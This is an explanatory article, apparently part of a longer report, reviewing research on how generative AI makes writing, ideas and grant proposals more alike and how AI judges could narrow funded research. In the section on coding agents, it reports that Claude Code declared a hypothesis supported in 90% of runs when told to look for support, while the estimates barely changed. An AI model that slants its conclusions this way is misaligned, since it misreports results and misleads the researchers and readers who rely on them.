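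Homogenisation means that works by different people or models become more alike. It can only happen to a group of works, so nobody can detect it by reading one essay.

### How researchers measure sameness

Most studies turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two texts with embeddings u and v,

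similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. A pool's diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between its texts.

Some researchers compare each text with the average of all the others instead of comparing texts in pairs, which gives higher figures. In a large pool where every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.64, each text's similarity to the average is about 0.80 (the square root of 0.64). Figures from different studies are therefore not comparable, and only differences between groups within a study mean much.

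Embeddings mix wording with meaning, so some researchers count ideas. Moon and colleagues studied 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay did, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026). A third approach is to score each text for structural features, such as depth of argument, and measure how much the scores vary.

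These measures can disagree. Two grant proposals can have identical headings and describe unrelated projects, or describe the same project in completely different words.

### Better stories, less variety

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

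Ratings for novelty were 5.4% higher when writers had access to one AI idea and 8.1% higher with access to five. Ratings for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable the story was, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. But the stories were also more similar to the average story in their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 with five. Those increases are about a tenth of the range among unassisted stories, whose similarity scores spanned only 8.1 points.

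AI assistance can improve each story while making the stories more alike. If a model gives ten mediocre writers the same good plot twist, all ten stories improve, so each writer is right to use it, but the collection has one twist where it might have had ten. In the experiment, the writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

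However, a larger gain does not always bring a larger loss of variety. Writers who could request five ideas improved more than those who could request one, but their stories were no more alike.

Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 experiment on generating ideas. Each person using ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but different users' ideas were more alike. According to a summary by Inoshita and colleagues, the model had suggested similar ideas to different people.

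### The average effect

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity with AI use, which publication bias did not explain. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

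Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that AI increased similarity most when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and less in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A funder's call for proposals seems closer to the transport problem, so the average effect may understate the effect on grant applications.

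Two of the analysis's other findings are more tentative because they rest on few studies. Essays and artworks produced outside the laboratory became slightly less varied after AI tools spread, although other things also changed over those years. People who had used AI also seemed to keep producing more similar work on later tasks. If that holds up, asking authors to write the final draft without AI may not fully restore the variety.

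### Essays that AI rewrote

An average effect doesn't show which aspects of writing become alike. Inoshita and colleagues looked at structure, using 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College. GPT-5-mini rewrote every essay three times, with a different prompt each time, and wrote another 1,375 essays from scratch. No students worked with the model, so the experiment represents a student who pastes in an essay and submits the output unchanged.

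GPT-5 scored all 6,875 essays on five structural features and on overall quality. For each feature, the researchers calculated

homogenisation = 1 − (variance of the rewritten essays / variance of the students' essays)

A value of 0.78 means that 78% of the variance disappeared, and a negative value means that the scores became more spread out.

| Feature | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
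|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links within and between paragraphs | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Originality of structure | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Depth of argument | 0.47 | −0.89 | 0.52 |
| Range of perspectives | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.46 |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

Much of the lost variety in how paragraphs connect came from weak essays catching up with strong ones, and few readers would miss it. When the model was asked only to improve the essay, coherence scores rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 for the least coherent third of essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the most coherent third.

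On both topics, two of the prompts made the essays more alike in depth of argument, but the prompt that asked for a stronger argument, with counterarguments and rebuttals, made them less alike. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not built into the technology.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement, because the researchers compared the depth of the arguments, not their content. If GPT-5-mini added the same two objections to every essay about the Electoral College, but developed them more fully in some than in others, the depth scores would vary more while the ideas became more alike. The spread was also modest in absolute terms, with the standard deviation rising from 0.27 to 0.37 on a five-point scale.

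Some of the lost variance may also come from GPT-5's scoring, because AI judges tend to give similar scores. A judge that gives almost every polished essay a 4 for coherence will make polished essays look uniform. Without human scores for the same essays, we can't tell how much of the lost variance came from the scoring.

### Where in the process a person contributes

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested which part of the work a person should do to keep stories varied. Each story passed through a chain of six stages, with a different contributor at each: plan, write, review, revise, then review and revise again. People did everything in some chains and GPT-4 Turbo did everything in others. In the remaining chains, people took just one of the four roles. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 versions of stories, and a separate group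 rated each version's creativity from 1 to 7.

The all-AI stories got higher ratings than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35) but were far less diverse (0.19 against 0.53). Two AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced stories in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter.

Giving people one role helped, but how much depended on the role:

| Human role in an otherwise AI chain | Diversity of the final stories |
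|---|---|
| Revise | 0.40 |
| Plan | 0.36 |
| Write | 0.28 |
| Review | 0.21 |

People who only reviewed had no significant effect on diversity. They could recommend a different story, but GPT-4 Turbo still did the rewriting. Human revisers affected it most, partly because no AI edited the text after them. They also had two turns per chain, while planners had one.

The comparison between human plans and human drafts best shows how AI narrows a pool of stories. The first drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft. Over the next two rounds of AI revision, diversity fell by 0.04 in the chains with human plans and by 0.076 in those with human drafts. Li and colleagues used another model, Grok 4.6, to label what each contributor in the all-human and all-AI chains had done to the plot. Paraphrase made up 44% of the AI's changes, whereas people more often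 removed or transformed parts of the story. Rewording leaves an unusual plot intact but smooths away unusual prose, which probably explains why variety from a human plan lasted longer.

Rewording can make a pool of stories look more diverse than it is. Over successive revisions, the all-AI stories moved slightly apart, by 0.024, while their plots hardly changed.

Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it kept diversity fairly high without lowering creativity. The evidence on creativity is weaker than the evidence on diversity, because there were only about two dozen chains per role and none of the differences in creativity between roles was statistically significant. Average creativity ratings ranged from 4.54 with human revisers to 5.33 with human reviewers.

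The AI's settings also exaggerated the gap in diversity between human and AI stories. Every call used the same random seed and a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's word choices vary. With new seeds and a higher temperature, the AI stories became more diverse but were still less diverse than the human ones at every stage. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model now.

The results suggest that it matters who thinks of the project in a grant application. In the example at the start, Barnett supplied the title and aim and the AI wrote the application, which is close to human planning. An applicant who instead asks the model for a project and then edits its draft starts from an idea that many others may have received.

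### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, suggests that if applicants used different models, their ideas would vary less than one might hope. As Khan and Wester (2026) explain in *Seeing the Hivemind*, the study found that each model repeated itself when asked the same thing again, and that models from different developers, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, also gave similar answers.

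Wenger and Kenett found a similar result when they compared 22 chatbots with 102 people on tests of verbal creativity. According to Dolan, individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. A reader who saw only one chatbot's answers would have no reason to suspect this similarity.

The most likely cause is that developers train their models on overlapping text from the internet. Khan and Wester add that training on human preferences rewards familiar answers.

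A model can be steered away from its usual answers. Khan and Wester built a tool that samples 12 answers to a prompt, averages their embeddings to locate the model's default answer, and then steers new text away from it. Measured diversity rose by 85% to 167%, and the 16 people who tried the tool rated its output as more coherent than ordinary output. But the tool ran on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and an unusual answer isn't necessarily a good one. Wenger and Kenett got nonsense when they simply made the chatbots' word choices more random.

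### Cases where AI did not narrow the range

Other experiments changed how the AI helps. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) had 486 people think of new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. One version of GPT-4.1 rewrote their ideas. Another offered analogies from other fields and then asked questions, leaving people to develop the ideas themselves. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the final ideas.

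People produced better ideas with either version than without AI (d = 0.55 for rewriting and 0.36 for questions). Ideas in the question group were more diverse than those in the rewriting group (d = 0.76). In a sample of 20 conversations with the rewriting version, 90% of people mostly accepted the new text.

Maier and colleagues also report that questioning widened the range of ideas, because people's final ideas lay further from the average initial idea than their first attempts had. This does not establish a wider range, because ideas that all moved in the same new direction would also end up further from the starting average without being any further from one another. The question group's ideas were also no more diverse than those of people using an ordinary chatbot. Questioning avoided the narrowing that came with rewriting, but it is unclear whether it added variety. The question group's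 ideas were of higher quality than those of ordinary chatbot users, who did no better than people without AI.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 participants wrote short essays alone, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, or with both in complementary roles, such as one raising counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants gave brief feedback but did not rewrite the essays. Another model then extracted three to five key points from each essay, so this measure reflects ideas more than prose.

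The average similarity between key points was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Only the difference between one assistant and none was statistically significant. The p-value for one assistant versus two was 0.065, so the evidence that a second assistant helps is promising but inconclusive. The experiment also changed the number of models and their roles together, so its results can't separate the two effects. Similarity rose only slightly with one assistant, perhaps because people still did all the writing.

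The evidence on AI agents is different because no person is involved after the initial instruction. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs.

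Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and in all three groups most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agreement on a right answer is a good sign, and reaching it by many methods makes it more credible.

This is good evidence that agents don't all settle on one standard analysis. But an agent can try many models within each run and still make similar choices from one run to the next. Codex used ordinary least-squares regression in 95% of its runs and logistic regression in almost none. On one outcome, a composite measure of support for social policy, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the measure from a more uniform set of survey questions.

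When the instructions told Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, though the estimates barely changed. Researchers who give their agents similarly slanted instructions could publish matching conclusions that the data do not support.

Most importantly for a pool of proposals, every agent received the same question, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would choose different questions on their own.

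### Wording, structure or ideas

The studies disagree less once it is clear what each one measured.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Overall meaning, mixed with wording | More alike with AI ideas |
| Inoshita and colleagues | Structure | More alike in coherence and layout; depth varied with the prompt |
| Li and colleagues | Overall meaning, plus changes to plot and wording | AI stories more alike; human plans and revisions restored some variety |
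| Maier and colleagues | Short ideas, mixed with wording | More alike after AI rewriting than after AI questions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Key points | Slightly more alike with one assistant |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Research methods and estimates | Varied methods, similar estimates |

The evidence for convergence is strongest on measures that mix wording with ideas, which makes it harder to interpret, because similar wording matters much less than similar ideas. A funder would lose little if AI gave a thousand different projects the same smooth prose. The results that come closest to isolating ideas also point toward convergence, but they range from a barely detectable effect when AI comments on a person's essay to repeated plots when AI invents the story.

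### What a narrower pool means for a judge

Suppose a funder can support ten projects, each with a 10% chance of a breakthrough. If the ten projects depend on unrelated ideas, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 65%. If all ten are versions of the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. Every proposal might be well written and deserve a high score on its own.

A narrower spread of quality can also make the best proposal worse, even when the average improves. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 proposals is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, it scores about 75. If AI raised the average to 55 but cut the standard deviation to 6, the best would score about 70.

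AI assistance can narrow the range of work by improving the weakest or by making the most original more ordinary. In the story experiment by Doshi and Hauser, weaker writers caught up and the strongest stayed about where they were, so a judge looking for the best story was no worse off. In the student essays, however, the 34 with the most original structures fell from an average of 2.86 to 2.05 out of 5 for originality when GPT-5-mini was simply asked to improve them. Part of that drop is to be expected, since essays chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time. But a model that pulls unusual work towards a standard template would produce the same pattern, and would weaken the work that a funder looking for new ideas most needs.

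Replacing the AI judge with a human panel would not bring that work back, because the panel can only choose from the ideas people submit.

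## What does repeated selection do to a pool of submissions?

People who want to win tend to study what won last time. A small model illustrates how quickly this can change a pool of submissions. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe any real funder.

### A model with one favoured style

Every entry has a quality, and quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. Half the entries are in AI style, and they are neither better nor worse than the rest. The judge measures quality perfectly but adds 5 points, or half a standard deviation, to anything in AI style:

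score = quality + 5 (if the entry is in AI style)

The top 10% of scores win, which puts the cut-off at 65.7 points. AI-style entries need a quality of only 60.7 to reach it, and 14.2% do. Other entries need a quality of 65.7, and 5.8% reach it. Since each style makes up half the pool, AI-style entries take 14.2 / (14.2 + 5.8) = 71% of the wins.

Now suppose that next year's entrants copy the winners' mix of styles, while the spread of quality stays the same. The new share of AI-style entries is

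next share = current share × (AI-style win rate / 10%)

and the process repeats.

| Round | Entries in AI style | AI-style entries that win | Other entries that win | Winners in AI style | Winners who would have lost on quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 71% | 21% |
| 2 | 71% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 86% | 15% |
| 3 | 86% | 10.9% | 4.2% | 94% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 10.4% | 3.9% | 98% | 4% |

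A style that starts at 1% of the pool makes up more than half of it after six rounds. Tougher competition speeds this up. If only the top 1% win, AI-style entries take 80% of the wins in the first round instead of 71%. A judge's bias therefore has a larger effect when a surge in applications lowers success rates.

### The damage to quality is temporary

In the first round, about one winner in five would have lost on quality alone. The winners' average quality is 67.0 instead of 67.5, a small drop because most of the entries that lost their places were only slightly better than the ones that replaced them. The change would matter to the applicants who lost grants, but a funder watching average quality would hardly notice it.

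The loss of quality peaks when about 40% of the pool is in AI style, and then shrinks. Once every submission is in that style, they all get the same 5 points, and the judge ranks by quality again. But as the style spreads, the few people who still write differently become less and less likely to win.

Variety does not recover in the same way, because nobody has a reason to go back to the old styles. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured one round of this process on 60 ICLR papers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They gave a language model each paper along with an AI review and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, and the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were.

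Some variety would disappear even under a fair judge. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models a public record of text from which later writers learn, and separates selection from drift, the accidental loss of rare forms. A form with frequency p has a (1 − p)^M chance of being missing from the next batch of M samples. In the contest above, if 1 entry in 100 takes an unusual approach and a fair judge picks 100 winners, there is about a 37% chance that none of them takes it. The approach would then disappear if entrants copied only winners.

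In Riis's model, the published record loses structure when publication merely reflects what is already common, but it can keep richer patterns when publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty. The proofs are for simple models that predict each word from the few before it, so they describe a mechanism but give little indication of how fast it would work in practice.

### Changing the assumptions

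Real judges make random errors as well as biased ones. If each score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the AI-style share grows more slowly, from 50% to 65%, 78% and then 87%. But the winners' average quality falls to about 62, so noise this large lowers quality roughly ten times as much as the style bonus does at its worst. The noise has one advantage, which is that it favours no trait, so authors have nothing to copy.

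A bias toward AI style has a larger effect when the judge responds only weakly to quality. If scores rise by only half a point for each point of quality, the same 5-point bonus makes up for 10 points of quality, and AI-style entries take 87% of the wins in the first round. Many AI reviewers give compressed scores, which can have this effect.

Slow imitation prolongs the harmful stage. If only a quarter of each year's entrants copy the winners' mix, AI style takes twelve rounds instead of three to exceed 90% of the pool.

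If imitating AI style also costs money, it can stop before everyone has adopted the style. The first person to adopt it gains almost 12 percentage points in the chance of winning, while the last gains about 6. If adoption costs 8.4% of the value of a win, for example, it pays only until half the pool has adopted the style. The pool then stays mixed, close to the point where the loss of quality is greatest. Imitation of wording is unlikely to stop this way, because AI editing costs almost nothing.

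The most important assumption is that the judge gives the bonus for wording. Suppose instead that it favours a kind of project, such as safe extensions of known work, whose true merit is 2.5 points lower on average. If the judge overrates these projects by 7.5 points, they still have a net advantage of 5 points and spread just as AI style did. But the loss is now permanent. When safe projects fill the pool, the winners average 65.0 instead of 67.5, a drop five times as large as the greatest loss in the wording version.

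The model of authors and reviewers by Liu and colleagues is a starker example. In their main illustration, an accepted paper is worth 1 unit to science if it is exploratory and 0.6 if it was written mainly to get accepted. The community publishes equally often in its two stable states, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the exploratory state and 0.39 in the other. Publication counts would not reveal this 40% loss. The loss depends entirely on the assumed values. When Liu and colleagues set the worth of acceptance-oriented papers at 1.2, the same behaviour produced a gain for science instead of a loss.

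In their model, when researchers doing acceptance-oriented work could produce twice as many papers, careful reviewing was no longer enough to keep the community in the exploratory state.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. An AI judge's score is a measure of merit, and it becomes a target as soon as money or publication depends on it.

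Part of the problem appears before anyone adapts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) points out that the correlation between a measure and the real goal can be far lower among the top-scoring options than in the whole pool. The paper calls it weak Goodhart if the correlation among those top options falls to about zero, and strong Goodhart if it turns negative.

In the first round of the contest above, scores correlate with quality at 0.97 across all entries, so a funder testing this judge on a sample of ordinary proposals would probably be very pleased with it. Among the winners, the correlation is 0.87. The decline is mild because the judge's error is never more than 5 points.

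Larger errors can be much more damaging. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the gap between measure and goal has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, optimizing harder for the measure can make the real result worse. If an AI judge's errors followed this pattern, an occasional absurdly high score would matter more than a small, steady bonus, because selection would pick out the entries that received such scores.

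The contest assumes that authors adopt AI style without neglecting anything else. If they instead take time away from experiments to tailor their papers to the judge, quality falls across the whole pool and stays low even after everyone has adopted the style.

### One judge for many decisions

An applicant rejected by one funder can usually try another. Suppose ten funders each accept 10% of proposals and judge independently. A typical proposal sent to all ten has about a 35% chance of being rejected by all of them (0.9^10). If all ten use the same judge and the same cut-off, that chance rises to 90%, because they all reach the same verdict. This situation, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm and so share its mistakes, is called algorithmic monoculture.

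Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, mention this danger to individuals, but their theorem is about a different harm. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each can use its own human ranking or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. It would often find someone better by ranking the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that both firms choose it, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings.

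The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't show that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how bad the outcome can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Using AI models from different developers may not make their judgments independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors. Some of the same pattern appears in peer review, where scores from the AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested correlated at 0.49 with one another and at only 0.15 with human scores.

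Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had instead ranked applicants randomly and independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error.

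In a second simulation by the same team, each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the favourites had offers from several firms and could choose. Firms that lost a favourite then moved down the list. So monoculture does not necessarily leave fewer people with jobs or grants, but it makes it much harder for someone who gets a low score to succeed elsewhere.

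The best field evidence comes from an older kind of hiring algorithm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022 using online games. The algorithms recommended that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions be rejected from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

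Some clustering is expected, because real applicants differ in ability and the same game results followed them from job to job. But every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's models if they had applied everywhere. Those models were trained separately for different employers, so a single general-purpose language model reading the same proposal for ten funders would probably give more uniform verdicts.

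### The closest experiment

*LLM-REVal* is the closest anyone has come to testing repeated selection on research papers. It took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had an AI system write a matching paper from each one's keywords. Three AI reviewers scored every paper, read a simulated author reply and scored the paper again. An AI area chair then gave a seventh score. Papers averaging 6 or more out of 10 were accepted. An AI system revised the others based on their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in all.

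The team first checked the AI reviewers on 100 other ICLR papers, where their verdicts matched the conference's 73.7% of the time. That figure probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because the test used rejected papers with human scores of 4 or below and accepted papers with scores of 6 or above, leaving out many of the difficult cases in between.

| First round | Human papers | AI papers |
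|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Won the matched comparison | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

A score difference of only 0.28 points led to a 29-percentage-point gap in acceptance because so many scores were close to the threshold. Excluding ties, the AI paper won 72% of the matched comparisons. In the model at the start of this section, an AI-style entry beats a randomly chosen other entry 64% of the time. If the two sets of papers were equally good, these reviewers favored the AI papers more strongly than the model assumes.

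Rejected AI papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09 after one revision, and human papers from 5.66 to 6.02. Selection may explain part of the rise, because papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the next time even if nobody changes a word, and the study did not rescore unrevised papers for comparison. Scores from three other models, which played no part in choosing the papers, are a fairer test. Between the originals and first revisions, these scores rose by less: 0.19 points with Qwen3, 0.10 with GPT-4o and not at all with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. People who checked the revised AI papers found improvement on just under half of the criticisms that rewriting could address, so some of the gain was real.

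By the third round, the reviewers had accepted every AI paper. After six rounds, they had still not accepted 5% of the human papers, whose average score had risen only from 5.49 to 5.61. These papers disproportionately dealt with bias, risk, adversarial attacks and other failings of AI. Human papers in general scored lower the more their abstracts used words such as "risk" and "limitation", but AI papers, which kept a positive tone whatever the subject, scored higher the more they used such words. The reviewers may therefore have been penalising a negative tone rather than the discussion of problems.

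The team has only thin evidence for its conclusion that AI reviewers undervalue critical research. Human reviewers at ICLR had given the stuck papers only about 5 out of 10, slightly less than the AI reviewers did, and had accepted one of them. The papers were stuck mainly because the AI reviewers had become so generous to everything else. Still, if the penalty is real, it is the permanent kind, because authors could escape it only by softening their criticism or choosing another subject.

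The human annotators' preference for the human-written papers is also uncertain, because it rests on only 30 judgments, of which 17 favoured the human paper and 10 the AI one. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The team also chose the pairs with the widest score gaps, where the AI reviewers were most likely to have erred. On the other hand, the team had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers, which should have made them less appealing.

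A bigger problem is that the AI system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. Reviewers saw only the manuscript, so nothing limited how clean and convincing the invented results could look. The AI papers' lead may therefore come partly from better-looking findings. In a separate test of the effect of prose, a language model polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase is nearly as large as the original gap between human and AI papers, so style could plausibly account for much of the gap.

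DeepSeek models also filled most of the roles. DeepSeek-R1 came up with the ideas and reviewed the papers, while DeepSeek-V3 wrote and revised them, so self-preference or a family effect could have raised the AI papers' scores. That doesn't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o and Gemini also gave the AI papers higher average scores on the three topics where the team tried them.

Most importantly for selection, no new papers entered after the first round, and no author learned from anyone else's success. The experiment therefore shows how rejected papers fare when they are repeatedly resubmitted to the same judge, but does not test the imitation that drives the model.

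### Revising with real experiments

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) removed one of these weaknesses by letting an AI system edit code and run experiments. The system revised 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, over five rounds. Papers improved more when an AI reviewer guided each revision than when the system followed a fixed instruction to criticise its own work. A second AI reviewer, which gave no guidance, also scored later versions higher, so the gains were not specific to one judge, though they could reflect preferences that AI judges share.

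The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. Its instructions were to keep each paper's central contribution, so the second figure is weak evidence of what AI could do with more freedom. *HLER* (2026), an AI system for economics research, showed a similar pattern in 12 runs. Its own reviewer's marks rose by 2.1 points for clarity and 0.3 for novelty.

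Revision of this kind makes papers better argued and better tested but doesn't change what they are about. Selection can change the ideas only by influencing which projects people abandon after a rejection and which they choose next.

### Evidence from real venues

*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform where AI reviews papers by people and by AI systems. The AI-written papers received lower average scores than the human ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. The AI papers may have been worse, so the reviewers could still have favored AI prose, but not by enough to put those papers ahead. Reviews arrived in about ten hours on average, and the speed encouraged authors to revise and resubmit. A cycle of review and revision that takes a year at a conference could in principle happen many times a month on such a platform.

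No field study has yet followed the full loop from AI verdicts to changed writing to new verdicts over several years. Wang and colleagues found that nobody has traced even one AI-assisted paper or review through a later AI system to a later publication decision. They did find working systems that join some of the steps, including SPARK, which trains an evaluator on past conference reviews and uses it to filter new AI-generated research ideas. An idea can therefore be rejected based on earlier reviewers' preferences before anyone writes the paper.

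## Could AI judging change which research gets funded?

AI judging could change which research gets funded. AI reviewers score proposals differently from human reviewers, and the organisers of at least one UK funding call have already used AI to reject proposals that no person had read. However, the best evidence of an effect on real grants comes from agencies where AI helped write the proposals and people decided which to fund.

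Bias in funding can do more damage than bias in publishing. Researchers whose paper is rejected have already done the research and can post it online, but a project denied funding may never happen.

### AI-assisted proposals at NIH and NSF

Outsiders rarely get to study grant proposals, because funders keep the unsuccessful ones confidential. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained both the successful and unsuccessful proposals that two large American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. About 1,600 had gone to the NSF and 4,100 to the NIH. They added the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards from the same years.

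They estimated α, the share of AI text in each abstract, using the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues. α was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. From 2023 on, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one centred on an α of roughly 10% to 15%.

They then measured each proposal's semantic distinctiveness, or how far its content lies from recently funded work. They turned each abstract into an embedding, averaged its distance from every abstract the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts within each year. An abstract at the 90th percentile is further from the previous year's awards than 90% of abstracts from its own year.

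To relate the two measures, they fitted the equation

distinctiveness = β × α + δ × log(funding) + year + field + investigator

The last term gives each investigator a separate baseline, so β reflects the difference between the same researcher's more and less AI-assisted proposals. It also removes the effect of any stable writing habit that raises α without AI use.

Proposals with more AI text were less distinctive at both agencies, among submissions as well as awards. An increase in α from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards.

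### Ideas or wording?

AI might make proposals sound alike without changing what they propose. To check, Qian and colleagues used abstracts from 2021 that GPT-3.5 had reduced to bullet points and then expanded back into prose. This changed the language heavily but was meant to keep the science. On average, the rewritten abstracts were almost exactly as far from the previous year's awards as the originals.

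The two groups of abstracts in the main data differ by only 10 to 15 points of α. If wording alone explained the drop of 4 or 5 percentile points between them, abstracts that a model had entirely rewritten should have moved several times as far. They barely moved in this check, so the AI-assisted proposals probably describe more familiar projects.

The finding depends somewhat on how the researchers detected AI text. When they estimated α using Gemini's vocabulary instead of GPT-3.5's, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suspect a mismatch in timing, since most researchers who used AI in 2023 used ChatGPT. This explanation is plausible, and the results with Claude and Llama were broadly consistent with the original results.

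Ranking abstracts within each year also limits what the study can show. Some proposals will always be at the 90th percentile, however narrow the pool becomes, and the year term in the equation removes any general trend. The results are therefore evidence that AI-assisted proposals are closer to funded work than other proposals from the same year, but not that the agencies' portfolios as a whole have narrowed.

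If AI use does cause the shift, its effect on a typical proposal is small. On a bell curve, 5 percentile points near the middle is about an eighth of a standard deviation. But if every proposal moved that far towards past awards, the share beyond the old 90th percentile for unusualness would fall from 10% to about 8%, so about a fifth of the most unusual proposals would drop below that cutoff.

It is also possible that AI doesn't cause the shift. Researchers may use AI more when writing up safe projects, perhaps because safe projects are easier to describe to a model or because researchers save their own effort for the risky ones. Comparing investigators with themselves cannot rule this out, and Qian and colleagues describe all their results as associations.

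### Who won, and what they published

At NIH, proposals with a high α were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with a low α. At NSF, the difference was not significant.

A four-point advantage is modest. If proposals with little AI text succeeded 20% of the time and those with more succeeded 24% of the time, a pool split evenly between them would become 55% AI-assisted after one round in which applicants imitated the winners. In the simple selection model with a bonus of half a standard deviation, the same pool reached 71%. Applicants may imitate the winners without studying them, because award abstracts are public and language models can learn from them during training.

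The NIH projects with a high α also produced about 5% more papers. Most of the extra papers were not highly cited, since the increase was not significant among the 5% most cited papers in their field and year. NSF projects showed no such difference. These counts cover only the first year or two of each grant, which gives some idea of a project's eventual output but may be too short for important work to appear.

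It is unclear why the agencies differ. Qian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that NIH panels may be readier to reward incremental projects that are sure to yield papers, and that AI helps applicants write that kind of proposal. They still found differences between the agencies when they compared only biomedical grants, so the mix of fields is not the whole explanation. The results also cannot show that NIH panels chose AI-assisted proposals because they were less distinctive, since AI-assisted proposals were less distinctive at NSF too and had no advantage there. NIH panels may have chosen them because they were clearer.

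### What the funders allow

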